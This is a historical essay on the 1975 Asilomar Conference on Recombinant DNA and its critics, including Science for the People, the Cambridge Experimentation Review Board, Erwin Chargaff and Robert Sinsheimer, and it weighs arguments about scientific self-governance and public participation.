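# Contemporary critics of the 1975 Asilomar Conference and its self-governance model

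## What the Asilomar conference decided and how it chose its question

About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met on the Californian coast from 24 to 27 February 1975 for the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA. They met to decide whether to resume a kind of genetic experiment that leading researchers had asked the whole field to stop the previous summer, and under what safety rules. They voted to resume, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, adopted their rules almost immediately. Asilomar has since become the standard example of self-governance in science, in which researchers judge the risks of their own work and write the rules for it.

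Critics attacked that arrangement from the start. Some objected that people who wanted to do the research had settled a question that belonged to the public. Others thought the participants should have asked whether anyone ought to move genes between species at all, rather than asking about laboratory safety. One of the critics, Robert Sinsheimer of the California Institute of Technology, had taken part in the conference.

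### Recombinant DNA and a postponed experiment

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different sources, often from different species. One enzyme cuts the DNA at a particular sequence and another seals the pieces together. Researchers typically splice the foreign piece into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry apart from their chromosome, and put the plasmid into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Each time the bacterium divides, it copies the foreign DNA along with its own. Researchers hoped to make drugs such as insulin this way, but Cobb (2025) recalls in *Money and murder* that they were also terrified of creating a disease by accident.

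That fear began in 1971, when Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and his graduate student Janet Mertz were planning to copy genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, inside *E. coli*. Mertz described the plan at a summer course, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so an escaped strain carrying tumour-virus genes might spread them to people. Berg took the call badly, but he asked around, found that he could not rule the danger out, and late that year put off introducing the hybrid into bacteria. By then Mertz had doubts of her own. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), she came to think that society, not scientists, should decide whether a discovery was for society's benefit.

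The technique soon became much easier. In 1972 Mertz and a colleague, Ronald Davis, found that an enzyme from Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco leaves "sticky" ends on any DNA it cuts, so pieces from unrelated organisms join readily. The next spring, Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford used the enzyme to combine two plasmids that carried antibiotic resistance, then copied the result in *E. coli*. They then did the same with frog DNA, working with John Morrow, another of Berg's students.

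### The 1974 moratorium

Boyer described the plasmid work in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, an informal meeting of specialists in New Hampshire. Two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, for a discussion of the hazards, and they set aside half an hour on the last morning. The participants who were still there voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, quotes their warning of hybrids "with biological activity of unpredictable nature".

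The Academy asked Berg to form a committee, and in July 1974 the committee published a letter calling on scientists throughout the world to defer two kinds of experiment:

- making new plasmids that would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to form toxins, where they had neither before;
- linking DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA.

This voluntary halt, known as the moratorium, did not cover all recombinant DNA work. The committee could not agree about experiments with ordinary animal DNA, and asked researchers only to weigh them carefully. It also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee, and proposed an international meeting of "involved scientists" on how to deal with the biohazards.

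By this point the question had already narrowed to hazards. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes a 1971 summer school in Sicily where Berg lectured on his SV40 work. The organisers set aside a session for the political and social implications of genetic engineering, and about eighty people stayed until midnight discussing its hazards and prospects. Participants at the Gordon Conference also wanted to discuss social implications as well as hazards, writes Peterson (2010) in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*. But Singer and Söll asked the Academy to look into the hazards, and Berg's committee made them the subject of the coming meeting.

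### Who came, and what Baltimore asked of them

Berg took suggestions but decided the final invitation list. About 90 of those invited were American and 60 came from a dozen other countries. Counts of those who attended differ by a few. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, states that the organisers invited people whom the session chairmen chose, people who were doing or contemplating recombinant DNA research, and experts who could help to assess the hazards. A few participants worked for companies, including General Electric and Merck. Philippe Kourilsky, who came from the Pasteur Institute in Paris, later regretted that there were no ecologists with a global point of view.

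Almost no outspoken critics attended, and accounts differ on why. Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard geneticist who belonged to the left-wing organisation Science for the People, was invited, but Peterson writes that he was unable to attend. According to the Science History Institute's *Science, Interrupted* (2025), a podcast that plays recordings from the conference, Beckwith was offered a place only after Pollack had turned his down, and refused it because he did not want to be the only person there who thought the work should stop. The organisers then declined to take a postdoctoral researcher from the same organisation in his place because they wanted senior people. Berg and Baltimore believed they had invited Jonathan King of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), but King said they had not. In *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting*, an eyewitness account, Dworkin (1978),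 one of the lawyers present, writes that the opponents boycotted the meeting. That seems too strong, since few of them had been offered a place.

Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they file no stories until the conference ended. David Baltimore, the MIT virologist who opened the conference, pointed them out to the audience and asked speakers not to simplify for the laymen present, because this was a scientific meeting. He said the task was to work out which experiments people should do and what precautions they had to take first. He wanted to spend more time on hazards than on benefits. If the participants could not agree, he said, there was "no one else to appeal to".

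Matthew Cobb, the zoologist and historian quoted above, says in the podcast that Baltimore also ruled out discussion of medical applications, which would include changing human genes, as well as commercial applications and biological weapons. Peterson likewise says the opening remarks limited the discussion to hazards, leaving aside misuse in war and the question of whether to do the research at all. Fredrickson worked from the same tapes but leaves these exclusions out of his summary of the speech. Baltimore (1975) confirmed at least the exclusion of weapons when he told the US arms control agency that May that the conference had not discussed them. He was keeping the meeting to the subject that Berg's committee had chosen seven months earlier, rather than narrowing the agenda on his own authority.

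The organisers counted "ethical and legal concerns" as one of their five subject areas. The printed programme, the National Academy of Sciences' *International Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), schedules those concerns for Wednesday evening, after dinner, and according to its outline the opening talk would only "touch on ethical issues insofar as responsibility is concerned". The one other policy item was a talk after lunch on Monday by Harold Green, a Washington lawyer, who told the scientists that government would ultimately determine the policy. That is hard to reconcile with Baltimore's remark that there was nobody else to appeal to. Dworkin recalled that when someone raised a policy question at any other time, the chair ignored it or ruled it out of order until Wednesday. He wrote that the idea of not doing the research at all never came up.

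### Containment to match the suspected hazard

Over the three days, the participants agreed that researchers could resume work, but had to put more barriers around experiments that looked more dangerous. Berg later said that this idea changed the course of the debate. People who could not agree on whether recombinant DNA was dangerous could still agree that some experiments were more worrying than others.

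The barriers were physical and biological. Physical containment means equipment and procedures that keep organisms in the laboratory, from gloves and safety cabinets to airlocks and compulsory showers. Biological containment means using bacteria and plasmids so weakened that they are unlikely to survive outside it. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge and one of the organisers, argued for biological containment on Tuesday afternoon. A group of specialists in bacterial viruses stayed up that night and had drafted a design for a safer carrier by morning. Cohen was less enthusiastic, and compared the talk of safer carriers to waiting for the Messiah.

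In the final text of *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) sorted experiments into four levels of risk. They put copying random pieces of monkey DNA in *E. coli* on the third level, "moderate risk", because the DNA of warm-blooded animals, and of primates in particular, is more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. This experiment required gloves, cabinets for transferring material, filters on the vacuum lines and a laboratory under negative pressure, so that air leaks in rather than out. The bacteria and plasmids also had to have a demonstrably restricted ability to grow outside the laboratory. The same experiment with frog DNA was "low risk". Researchers only had to ban pipetting by mouth, keep outsiders out, use a cabinet for anything that throws up a spray, and choose the safest bacterium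 and plasmid available at the time.

The conference kept some experiments off limits altogether: copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, copying DNA containing toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of a culture whose recombinant DNA could make a harmful product.

None of these risk levels was based on measurement. Berg and colleagues conceded that estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first" and that little was known about how laboratory bacteria fare in the outside world. They called for research on that question and expected to revise the levels up or down in light of the results. The participants therefore agreed to resume the work before anyone had tested the main hazard. This was reasonable if the barriers were good, but less so to someone who distrusted the people grading the risks.

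### Objections from both sides of the room

Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, thought the proposals for animal viruses too loose. In 1971 he had been reluctant to share his own hybrid viruses with other laboratories unless they acknowledged the dangers and agreed to precautions. At Asilomar the rest of his working group held that existing rules for moderate-risk tumour viruses were enough for most experiments. Lewis wrote a one-man minority report saying that such work should wait until safer carriers existed. (By Peterson's account, he went further and asked for more data before any recombinant DNA work.) The group moved towards him within a day, and Lewis got most of what he wanted. The final statement allowed most experiments with animal viruses only in hosts and carriers that grow poorly outside the laboratory, with an exception for purified, harmless segments of viral DNA.

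Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate from Stanford, had the opposite worry. When the working group on plasmids presented a long, strict scheme on Tuesday, he warned of its recommendations "crystallizing into legislation". His worry was justified, since Congress and several states and towns were soon drafting bills on the research. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the moratorium without adopting the plasmid report's restrictions. Singer asked him what had changed in six months, but no answer is audible on the tapes.

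Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of gut infection, attacked the plasmid group's competence. He asked its members to raise their hands if they had experience handling microbes that cause epidemics, and they admitted, rather sheepishly, that they had too little. The criticism was fair. Norton Zinder, who helped write the moratorium, said later in 1975 that most early workers in the field had very little training in microbiology. Anderson seems to have thought that people who knew disease organisms better would have been less alarmed, and he was not asking for more caution. He and a colleague had brought evidence that *E. coli* K-12, the laboratory strain that most researchers used, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria.

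### The lawyers and the last morning

The lawyers finally spoke on Wednesday evening, the same day Science for the People handed out an open letter demanding public participation. Daniel Singer, Maxine Singer's husband and vice-president of a bioethics institute, told the scientists that the public was paying for the research and would have to have a say in it. Alexander Capron criticised them for avoiding the policy questions they had come to address. Dworkin, who spoke third, explained that they might be liable if their work injured anyone, and that the secretary of labor might have the final say over their rules. These points were elementary to a lawyer, but they frightened the audience. Dworkin advised the scientists to err on the side of overregulating themselves if they wanted to keep outsiders away. Several of the people who drafted the conference statement that night told him the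 next day that the session had a major effect on it. Self-interest therefore influenced the statement, much as the critics suspected, though in this case it probably made the rules stricter.

Participants received the draft at 8:30 on Thursday morning and had to finish by noon. Brenner suggested testing opinion on a single sentence: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Nearly everyone raised a hand. The group then went through the draft section by section, and amendments came from the floor too fast for Dworkin to write them down. Lederberg complained that the organisers were railroading the meeting. Dworkin remembered no other complaints, but Fredrickson's account includes several, including one from a man who shouted that someone had "prostituted" his working group's text.

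As the lunch bell rang, Berg called for a show of hands on the whole statement. Cohen protested that he could not support something without seeing the wording. Four or five people voted against, including Cohen, Lederberg and Watson. At least Lederberg and Watson had been arguing for fewer restrictions, so the margin is poor evidence of what people who wanted more restrictions would have said. The participants never reached the draft's fifth section. The organisers cut it from the final version and attached to their report an outline of possible ways to monitor compliance.

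The NIH's new advisory committee held its first meeting the next day, 28 February, and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The organisers had not finished redrafting the text, and they did not send it to the Academy for review until two months later. The full NIH guidelines followed on 23 June 1976. Leber (2025) notes in *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape* that they kept the combination of physical and biological containment.

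## Science for the People and Jonathan King on who should decide, 1975–1977

The open letter that Science for the People handed out at Asilomar came from people who did this kind of biology themselves. In *Open Letter to the Asilomar Conference on Hazards of Recombinant DNA*, Ausubel, Beckwith and colleagues told the participants that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely on their own. They wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a part in the decision. Jonathan King also signed the letter. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, quotes the signers' reasoning that laboratory work affected a "larger community", so nobody should settle the matter "without public participation".

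The participants never formally discussed the letter, and the next morning they voted to resume the research. Over the following two years, the signers and their colleagues in Boston worked out why researchers should not decide alone and who should decide with them.

### Who gains and who is at risk

Their case began with a conflict of interest. In *Gene Implantation* (1976), an article in Science for the People's magazine, the organisation's Boston group complained that the experimenters had acted as "prosecutor, judge, and jury" for their own experiments.

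This argument does not depend on accusing scientists of bad faith. Park and Thacher (1977), in *Dealing With Experts*, listed what a researcher stood to gain from moving fast: publications, appointments, the esteem of colleagues and eventually a way into business and government. They added that many scientists sincerely believe better technology makes a better world, and so tend to be optimistic about it. Since nobody had measured the hazards, any estimate of them was partly a guess, and people's guesses lean towards what they hope is true. Much of the risk fell on technicians, who handled the bacteria every day, and on the general public, who might catch whatever escaped and who also paid for the research. So the people who would gain from an experiment should not be the only ones to judge whether it was safe enough for everybody else.

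Berg and his colleagues had already conceded the point about guesswork by calling their own risk estimates intuitive. The rest of the argument depended on who was in danger. In a later paper, which a House subcommittee printed in *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977), the Boston group separated two cases. If an experiment endangers only the people in the laboratory, safety procedures need only satisfy them. If it endangers the public, the public must decide. In 1976 nobody knew whether weakened *E. coli* could survive outside the laboratory. If it could not, the public would, by this reasoning, lose much of its claim to a say on safety, though the group also held that the social consequences of research were a public matter.

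Some of the evidence was poor. The group wrote that the research directors had consulted no experts in fields such as epidemiology, but Ephraim Anderson, who had dealt with epidemics, was at Asilomar and questioned the plasmid group's competence. Science for the People also cited 423 infections and three deaths in 25 years at Fort Detrick, the US Army's biological laboratories. Those figures show that containment fails, but the staff were handling organisms already known to cause disease. The worst example was the warning that *E. coli* carrying a working insulin gene would swiftly kill anyone whose gut it entered. Insulin is a protein that the gut breaks down, which is why diabetics have to inject it.

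The group also saw little harm in delay. Its members wrote in 1976 that a medical benefit would be worth the same whether it arrived in 20 years or 25. That is hard to accept on behalf of anyone who falls ill in between. In their later paper, they argued instead that the promised benefits were not real. They said that slaughterhouses could supply more insulin if they collected pig pancreases efficiently, that drugs were expensive because of advertising and profit rather than because they were hard to make, and that new crops would not feed people who could not afford food. If all of that was right, delay would do little harm, but the group's case now depended on being right about medicine and farming as well as about who should decide.

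### From safety committees to a vote for every citizen

Science for the People's early proposals were modest, and nothing in its letter to the NIH committee drafting the guidelines would have stopped the research. The letter, signed by Allen Silverstone of MIT's Cancer Research Center, proposed that anyone who wanted NIH money for this research first file a public biohazard impact statement describing the possible effects on workers' health and the surrounding environment. It also proposed local safety committees with guaranteed authority to restrict hazardous work, on which technicians, students, clerical workers and custodians would sit beside the researchers. Silverstone worried that the pressure to publish made people hurry and forget about safety.

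The demand for seats on the committees came out of ordinary complaints about laboratory work. Scheffler recounts that in the spring of 1976, Science for the People's MIT chapter surveyed 150 technicians, graduate students and others, and drew attention to a lack of clean places to eat, too little training, no occupational health service and nobody to enforce safety practice. The NIH guidelines required local committees, but the group predicted that research directors would fill them unless workers organised.

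By 1977 the group was asking for much more. In its paper in the House record, it called for delaying the research while the country created a political institution to bring the public into the decision, and stated that "every citizen should have a vote". Until more was known about the risks, only a few isolated laboratories with maximum containment would work on genes from animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have nuclei. The group denied that it was attacking freedom of inquiry. It said scientists could ask any question they liked, but had no right to create hazards for others while answering it, just as they had no right to experiment on people without regard for their safety. This is a reasonable limit. The group never explained how the new institution would work or exactly what citizens would vote on, but its members thought the lack of such a body did not justify going ahead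 without the public.

King had helped with that paper but did not write it. In his own, more practical testimony to the House subcommittee on 3 May 1977, he asked Congress to help citizens' groups pay for technical advice. He said scientists in Cambridge had written leaflets for lay readers but had to pay for the printing themselves. He also wanted every geneticist to learn how governments had misused genetics, and called it a scandal that he had gone through twenty years of education without hearing of the Nazi sterilisation law. He said he did not want to repress research, only to "make it easier to do the kind we need" and a little harder to do the kind that causes harm. Albert Wheeler, the mayor of Ann Arbor, picked up King's point from earlier in the session that there needed to be a body that answered to the community, and not necessarily to the university.

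Ray Thornton, the chairman, disliked the German comparison. He said Hitler's crimes were the acts of a government, not of scientists in a laboratory, and grew out of ignorance rather than knowledge. His reply did not address King's claim that a faction of German geneticists had wanted to apply its science to the population, and moved quickly once it had a government that agreed.

### Beckwith's refusal to use the technique

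Beckwith had stayed away from Asilomar, but he spoke at the forum on recombinant DNA that the National Academy of Sciences held in Washington in March 1977. By then the Academy was inviting opponents as well as supporters. Deric's *Forum on DNA Research Starts Today* lists Beckwith and the Harvard biologist Ruth Hubbard among the invited speakers.

Beckwith told the forum that recombinant DNA would have made some of his laboratory's experiments much easier, but that he and his colleagues had decided not to use it at all. He saw no danger in those particular experiments, but he did not want to help develop a technology that he expected to harm society by leading to the genetic engineering of people (published talk, Beckwith 1977, in *Recombinant DNA*).

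Beckwith had some reason to think this could come soon. In 1969 his laboratory had purified a bacterial gene and publicly warned about where such work was heading. Most scientists answered that purifying human genes was decades off or impossible, but Beckwith said it had taken four years.

King objected to what he called the "genetic fix", in which the powerful treat a social problem as a defect in somebody's genes, but not to every genetic intervention in people. He said General Motors required women of child-bearing age to be sterilised if they wanted jobs in plants contaminated with lead oxide, when it could have cleaned up the lead. American schools were giving about a million children a year drugs, usually amphetamines, to control behaviour that he blamed mainly on crowded classrooms and other social conditions. A future school might alter the children's genes instead, and although parents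 could protest and get a drug stopped, nobody would be able to remove the gene.

Beckwith's scenarios were speculative, but he found a real example of the attitude that worried him in Baltimore, who had said of doing without recombinant DNA, "We have lived with famine, virus and cancer, and we can continue to." Beckwith thought this treated hunger as a laboratory problem, when its causes were mostly economic. According to an editorial note to the published talk, Baltimore conceded at the forum that supporters had overdramatised the benefits because they thought they had to justify the research to the public. The note comes from Beckwith's side, but it also describes Baltimore as a past donor to Science for the People, so it is hardly a hostile caricature. If it is accurate, the public was relying for advice on people who had exaggerated the benefits to win its support.

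Beckwith's argument needs a different remedy from the group's earlier one. The 1976 article had expressly set human genetic engineering aside to concentrate on health hazards, and a committee of technicians and custodians can check whether a laboratory is safe. Beckwith thought society should decide whether it wanted the technology before anyone developed it, a decision such a committee cannot make.

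### What the organisers answered

Senator Edward Kennedy had taken up the complaint about procedure within months of the conference. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* dates Kennedy's first hearings on possible federal rules to April 1975. That year he criticised scientists for making public policy and for doing so in private. The charge of privacy was not quite fair, since the organisers had let journalists in, and Leber notes that even *Rolling Stone* ran a report of several pages that June. But the reporters had come only to watch, and the public read about the decisions afterwards without having taken part in them.

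Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, gave the fullest reply in her talk at the Academy forum, which the U.S. House of Representatives also printed. She said the organisers had treated recombinant DNA as a safety problem, and that some people thought this too narrow. She agreed that scientists and the public should consider the ethics of future applications, but in a broader setting and with more people than technical questions of laboratory practice required. She also thought responsibility for applying knowledge could logically come only after somebody had the knowledge, and she called demanding it before the research "a sham".

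Singer pointed out that the guidelines had already slowed the work by making laboratories wait for approval, special facilities and certified strains of bacteria. She found this frustrating but useful, because it left time to consider results as they came in. Researchers had even destroyed material they had made legitimately under the Asilomar rules, because the stricter NIH guidelines prohibited it. That is good evidence that self-governance could bind the people who practised it, though she noted that the guidelines did not cover work done without federal money.

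Singer and Beckwith differed most over timing. She thought people could wait and control the uses, whereas he thought that once the tools existed somebody would use them. Her position would have been stronger if she could have named the broader setting for the ethical discussion, but no such body existed in 1975, and the organisers had not proposed one.

Singer wrote in a letter that supporters of the research had "clearly established their willingness to take part in" public debate. She had, but Sidney Udenfriend, a member of the NIH advisory committee, was less willing. Park and Thacher quote him as fearing "brush fires" if communities became involved in decisions about biohazards. If non-scientists could question one area of research, he said, they might question others. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH during the controversy, later wrote that the controversy's central theme was scientists'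 belief in their right to regulate themselves.

### A citizens' board in Cambridge

The critics soon had a chance to try their alternative. Early in 1976, more than 600 people attended a two-day public forum held by the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor, which then approved the research subject to the NIH guidelines. Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, went further and let residents without expertise in the field examine the question.

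Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, the second-strictest grade of physical containment. In February 1976 it announced a public meeting in the classified pages of a local newspaper. According to Scheffler, the notice mentioned renovating space for research on "animal cells, tumors, viruses, and plasmids" but left out recombinant DNA. Few people came. But several biologists inside the university objected, above all Hubbard and her husband George Wald, a Nobel laureate. Hubbard asked whether visitors to the building might become infected. The chairman of Harvard's biohazards committee tried to calm people by asking why they were talking only about Cambridge when an escaped organism could just as well threaten the whole world.

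In June the *Boston Phoenix*, an alternative weekly, put the dispute on its cover, and one of Mayor Alfred Vellucci's secretaries noticed it. Vellucci enjoyed fighting Harvard, and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard to solve the parking problem. After talking to Hubbard and Wald, he called for public hearings. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) reports overflow audiences at both hearings, on 23 June and 7 July. The NIH issued its guidelines on the day of the first hearing.

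Vellucci was theatrical, but he sensibly asked whether the experiments would be safer in a P4 laboratory far from any town than in a P3 laboratory in one of the most crowded cities in the country. He asked the dean of Harvard's School of Public Health how he would feel if the laboratory were being built in Brookline, where the dean lived. The dean said he would sympathise with the mayor. Massachusetts cities had long had the power to remove threats to public health, so the council could act without anyone's permission.

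The Cambridge City Council halted the research and set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. Accounts of the halt differ. Scheffler describes a three-month moratorium on all recombinant DNA work, while Park and Thacher describe a six-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments. Time's *Doomsday* (1977) limits it to P3 research and adds that Harvard and MIT agreed to it at the council's request. The halt lasted more than three months in any case, since The Economist's *One city's concern* put the delay at seven months by the time the council voted in February 1977.

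The city manager chose board members who had no personal or professional stake in the research. They included a nurse, a social worker, two physicians, a businessman and a homemaker. The first chairman gave up his vote because he was also the city's acting health commissioner. Sheldon Krimsky, the university teacher on the board, was close to Science for the People, so the selection was not perfectly neutral. The members met every two weeks for more than four months and heard 75 hours of testimony from NIH officials and laboratory technicians.

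In January 1977 the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines and some extra rules. The universities would have to strengthen their biohazard committees, monitor for escaping bacteria and plasmids, and study the health of local people. A citywide committee would oversee the work. The board also asked the federal government to extend its guidelines to industry and keep a register of laboratory workers, so that researchers could trace diseases that took years to appear. Park and Thacher called the requirements significantly stricter than the NIH's, while *Time* called them "only slightly more strict". Most of the additions Park and Thacher list concern supervision, so each description has some merit. The council adopted the rules on 7 February, although by Park and Thacher's account it came close to banning P3 and P4 work indefinitely.

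The board's members had shown that lay people could follow a technical dispute and reach a moderate conclusion. At the Academy forum a few weeks later, Singer praised their "worthy report" and said that it must quiet doubts about the public's ability to handle complex technical issues. Krimsky thought the members had also noticed that many of the assurances they heard rested on analogy and on extrapolation from little data, a point the experts had passed over.

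But the board did not ask the larger question either. Its members wrote that philosophical issues lay beyond their charge, which was public health. They called for the broadest possible discussion of those issues elsewhere and insisted that the "inner circles of the scientific establishment" must not settle the balance of risks and benefits. Park and Thacher were disappointed that the board did not ask who would profit from genetic engineering and which alternatives people were ignoring, though they doubted that any citizens' committee under so much scrutiny could have gone so far. Putting the public in charge did not by itself widen the agenda, because the council had defined the task narrowly, much as Berg's committee had done in 1974.

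Historians disagree about how much the Cambridge episode mattered. Leber thinks it was less revolutionary than its reputation as a model of public participation suggests. The historian Charles Weiner had started an archive on recombinant DNA at MIT in 1975, and he and his team recorded the hearings and interviewed the participants. Many later histories relied on this material, and some were written by participants such as Krimsky and Hubbard. In Leber's view, these histories exaggerated the episode's importance.

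As evidence of the episode's importance, Scheffler counts ninety communities in the Boston area that had passed their own recombinant DNA rules by 2024, most of them in response to companies rather than universities. This is better evidence of a lasting effect than anything Vellucci said, although not quite the effect that Science for the People had wanted. Biotechnology firms found that clear local rules protected them from sudden public alarm, and came to see such rules as a reason to build in a town rather than avoid it.

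## Chargaff and Sinsheimer on ethics and irreversible change, 1975–1977

The Cambridge board had left the philosophical issues to others. Erwin Chargaff, a biochemist who had spent most of his career at Columbia University, and Robert Sinsheimer, who headed the biology division at Caltech, had been raising them since 1975. Both feared that researchers would make an organism that nobody could take back, and *Time* presented their views as similar. But Chargaff came to regard tampering with the balance of nature as a crime, while Sinsheimer wanted the benefits of the research and thought the safety rules were too weak.

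### The incendiaries' fire brigade

Recombinant DNA depended partly on Chargaff's own work. In the late 1940s his laboratory found that DNA contains as much adenine as thymine, and as much guanine as cytosine. The double helix explained these equal amounts, because each of the four bases pairs with its partner on the opposite strand. The same pairing holds the "sticky" ends of DNA fragments together.

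Sinsheimer (1992), in *Robert L. Sinsheimer*, an oral history for Caltech's archives, said Chargaff was embittered because he felt he should have shared the Nobel Prize with Watson and Crick. Chargaff (1978), in *Heraclitean Fire*, traced his hostility back to the atomic bombs of 1945, which he wrote had shown him a link between science and murder. He also wrote that Nazi eugenics had grown out of the same mechanistic thinking as much of modern science.

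Chargaff did not attend Asilomar. In "Profitable Wonders", an essay written soon afterwards and included in *Voices in the Labyrinth* (Chargaff, 1977), he called the conference a church council at which "molecular bishops" condemned heresies that they had been the first to commit. He wrote that it was probably the first time in history that "the incendiaries formed their own fire ...", and that the list of forbidden experiments read like the conveners' combined curriculum vitae.

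The joke was fairly accurate. The 1974 letter covered experiments like Berg's postponed work with a tumour virus and the joining of resistance plasmids by Cohen and Boyer, both of whom signed the letter. The joke fits these three better than it fits Maxine Singer or Sydney Brenner, who had not pioneered the technique.

Chargaff, like Science for the People, made a charge of self-interest, but the curriculum vitae is weak evidence for it because people who wanted only to protect their own research were unlikely to start by forbidding it. He was also wrong to write that genetic engineering had "lately been outlawed", since the participants had just voted to resume most of it. His better point was that prohibition would not last. He expected researchers to take gene splicing in every possible direction and to be unable to resist putting genes into patients who lacked them.

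### A new form of life that nobody can recall

Chargaff set out his case more fully in a letter, "On the Dangers of Genetic Meddling", which *Science* printed on 4 June 1976, less than three weeks before the NIH issued its guidelines. He began by calling the choice of *E. coli* as the host the cardinal folly. Researchers used it because they knew more about it than about any other organism, but Chargaff thought this a poor reason to pick a microbe that lives in the human gut. He argued that, with patience, they could learn as much about one that cannot live in people or animals. When colleagues told him they were in a hurry to help the sick, he replied that none of them had explained how they would do so.

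He expected the objection that the laboratory strains were too weak to live in the intestine, and answered that bacteria exchange genes there. He quoted a microbiology textbook, according to which such exchanges may occasionally make harmless gut bacteria virulent. A weakened strain might therefore pass its foreign DNA to a healthy one before dying.

Chargaff then argued that creating new organisms was irreversible. People can stop splitting the atom, visiting the moon or using aerosols, he wrote, "but you cannot recall a new form of life". He warned that a viable *E. coli* cell containing a piece of animal DNA would outlive the reader's grandchildren.

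A bacterium that had spread through the population almost certainly could not be recalled, but Bernard Davis, a bacteriologist at Harvard Medical School, thought the critics had simply assumed that it would survive and spread. *Darwin, Pasteur, and the Andromeda Strain*, in the Harvard Crimson, condenses the lecture he gave on 5 January 1977. Davis said that strains of *E. coli* compete intensely in the gut to grow quickly, scavenge food and cling to the lining, and that most new strains disappear within days. *E. coli* K-12 had spent at least thirty years adapting to laboratory food, and he compared it to a hothouse plant thrown out among weeds. Extra DNA, he argued, would usually handicap it further. If he was right, the new organism would die out on its own and would not need to be recalled.

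This was a strong reply to Chargaff's prediction, but Davis left open the possibility that a plasmid could move into a better adapted strain before its host disappeared. He called this the important question and said it required extensive investigation. Chargaff had asked the same question in his letter, and an experiment could answer it.

Davis also distinguished between infecting a laboratory worker and starting an epidemic. He pointed out that none of the 423 infections at Fort Detrick that Science for the People had cited had spread to anyone outside the laboratory. The US Communicable Disease Center had recorded 150 laboratory infections, and only one had passed to a relative. He knew of about two dozen small outbreaks elsewhere. These were mostly respiratory, and gut infections should spread even less easily because sewers and clean water stop them. Davis still wanted anyone doing this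 research to learn the standard techniques of medical microbiology, because a large enough dose of a toxin-producing strain could cause illness even if the bacteria survived only briefly.

Chargaff said he feared something much worse than virulence, but did not specify what. His one example, which he called a "fantastic improbability", was that a hormone gene that normally works only in specialised cells might cause cancer if it reached the intestine. He also complained that biologists did not yet understand the spacers and repeated stretches in animal DNA, and so were moving genes without knowing what controlled them. That was a fair description of what was known in 1976. But he then wrote that the worst of it was that "we shall never know" what the new bacteria had done, which made his claim of harm impossible to disprove.

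### Whether one generation may take the risk

Chargaff argued that the committees writing the rules consisted almost entirely of advocates of the research and had misunderstood the problem, which he considered more an ethical problem than one of public health. For him, the main question was whether people had the right to put another "fearful load" on future generations, who would already have to deal with nuclear waste. He wrote that the world is "given to us on loan" and asked whether anyone had the right to counteract "the evolutionary wisdom of millions of years" to satisfy the ambition and curiosity of a few scientists.

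Stanley Cohen answered the last question with sarcasm. He told *Time* in 1977 that evolutionary wisdom had produced the gene combinations for bubonic plague, smallpox, yellow fever, typhoid, polio and cancer. He added that people had been intervening in nature for centuries by breeding animals and crossing plants, and more recently by using vaccines and antibiotics.

Cohen was right that nature is no guide to what is good for people. Evolution produced smallpox, so the fact that it never produced a particular combination of genes is no argument against making one. But he did not answer the question about future generations. Plague and smallpox also show how much harm an organism can do once it spreads by itself, which was Chargaff's worry. Breeding is a better precedent, since farmers also changed the world for their descendants without asking them. To object to gene splicing but not to breeding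 wheat, Chargaff had to show that the new organisms were more dangerous or harder to get rid of than crops, which depends on facts about bacteria.

Even if experiments showed that a hazard was small, they could not settle how small it must be before one generation may impose it on another. Descendants would also inherit any medicines that came from the research, so the duty to them is not only a reason for restraint. Chargaff gave this benefit little weight. When he imagined colleagues offering him cheap insulin and cereals that take their nitrogen from the air, he replied, "maybe Yes, maybe No".

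The proposals in Chargaff's letter were more moderate than his language. He wanted a moratorium while Congress wrote a law banning bacterial hosts that naturally live in people and creating an authority "truly representative of the population" to license research on safer ones. Genetic engineering would be a federal monopoly, and all of it would eventually take place at one site, such as Fort Detrick. This plan would have allowed research to continue under licence, which is difficult to reconcile with his statement two years later, in *Heraclitean Fire*, that interfering with nature's balance was "an unthinkable crime".

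### How Sinsheimer became a critic

Sinsheimer had been giving public talks on the promise and dangers of gene manipulation since the mid-1960s, and in 1967 he and Arthur Kornberg made infectious viral DNA in a test tube. He also had a student try to splice foreign genes into a virus. Yet recombinant DNA did not alarm him at first. In the oral history, Sinsheimer recalled thinking that it called for no more precautions than other laboratory work, because he was considering only the researchers' safety.

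Sinsheimer began to worry because of a different set of experiments, in which some laboratories were mutating and crossing animal tumour viruses. There was evidence that a cat virus and a baboon virus were related, so one had probably jumped between species, and he wondered whether somebody might accidentally make a tumour virus that infected people. He then reconsidered *E. coli* and was most concerned about "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers insert random pieces of an organism's DNA into it without knowing which genes they contain. If one of those genes made a toxin, the bacterium could carry it into the human gut.

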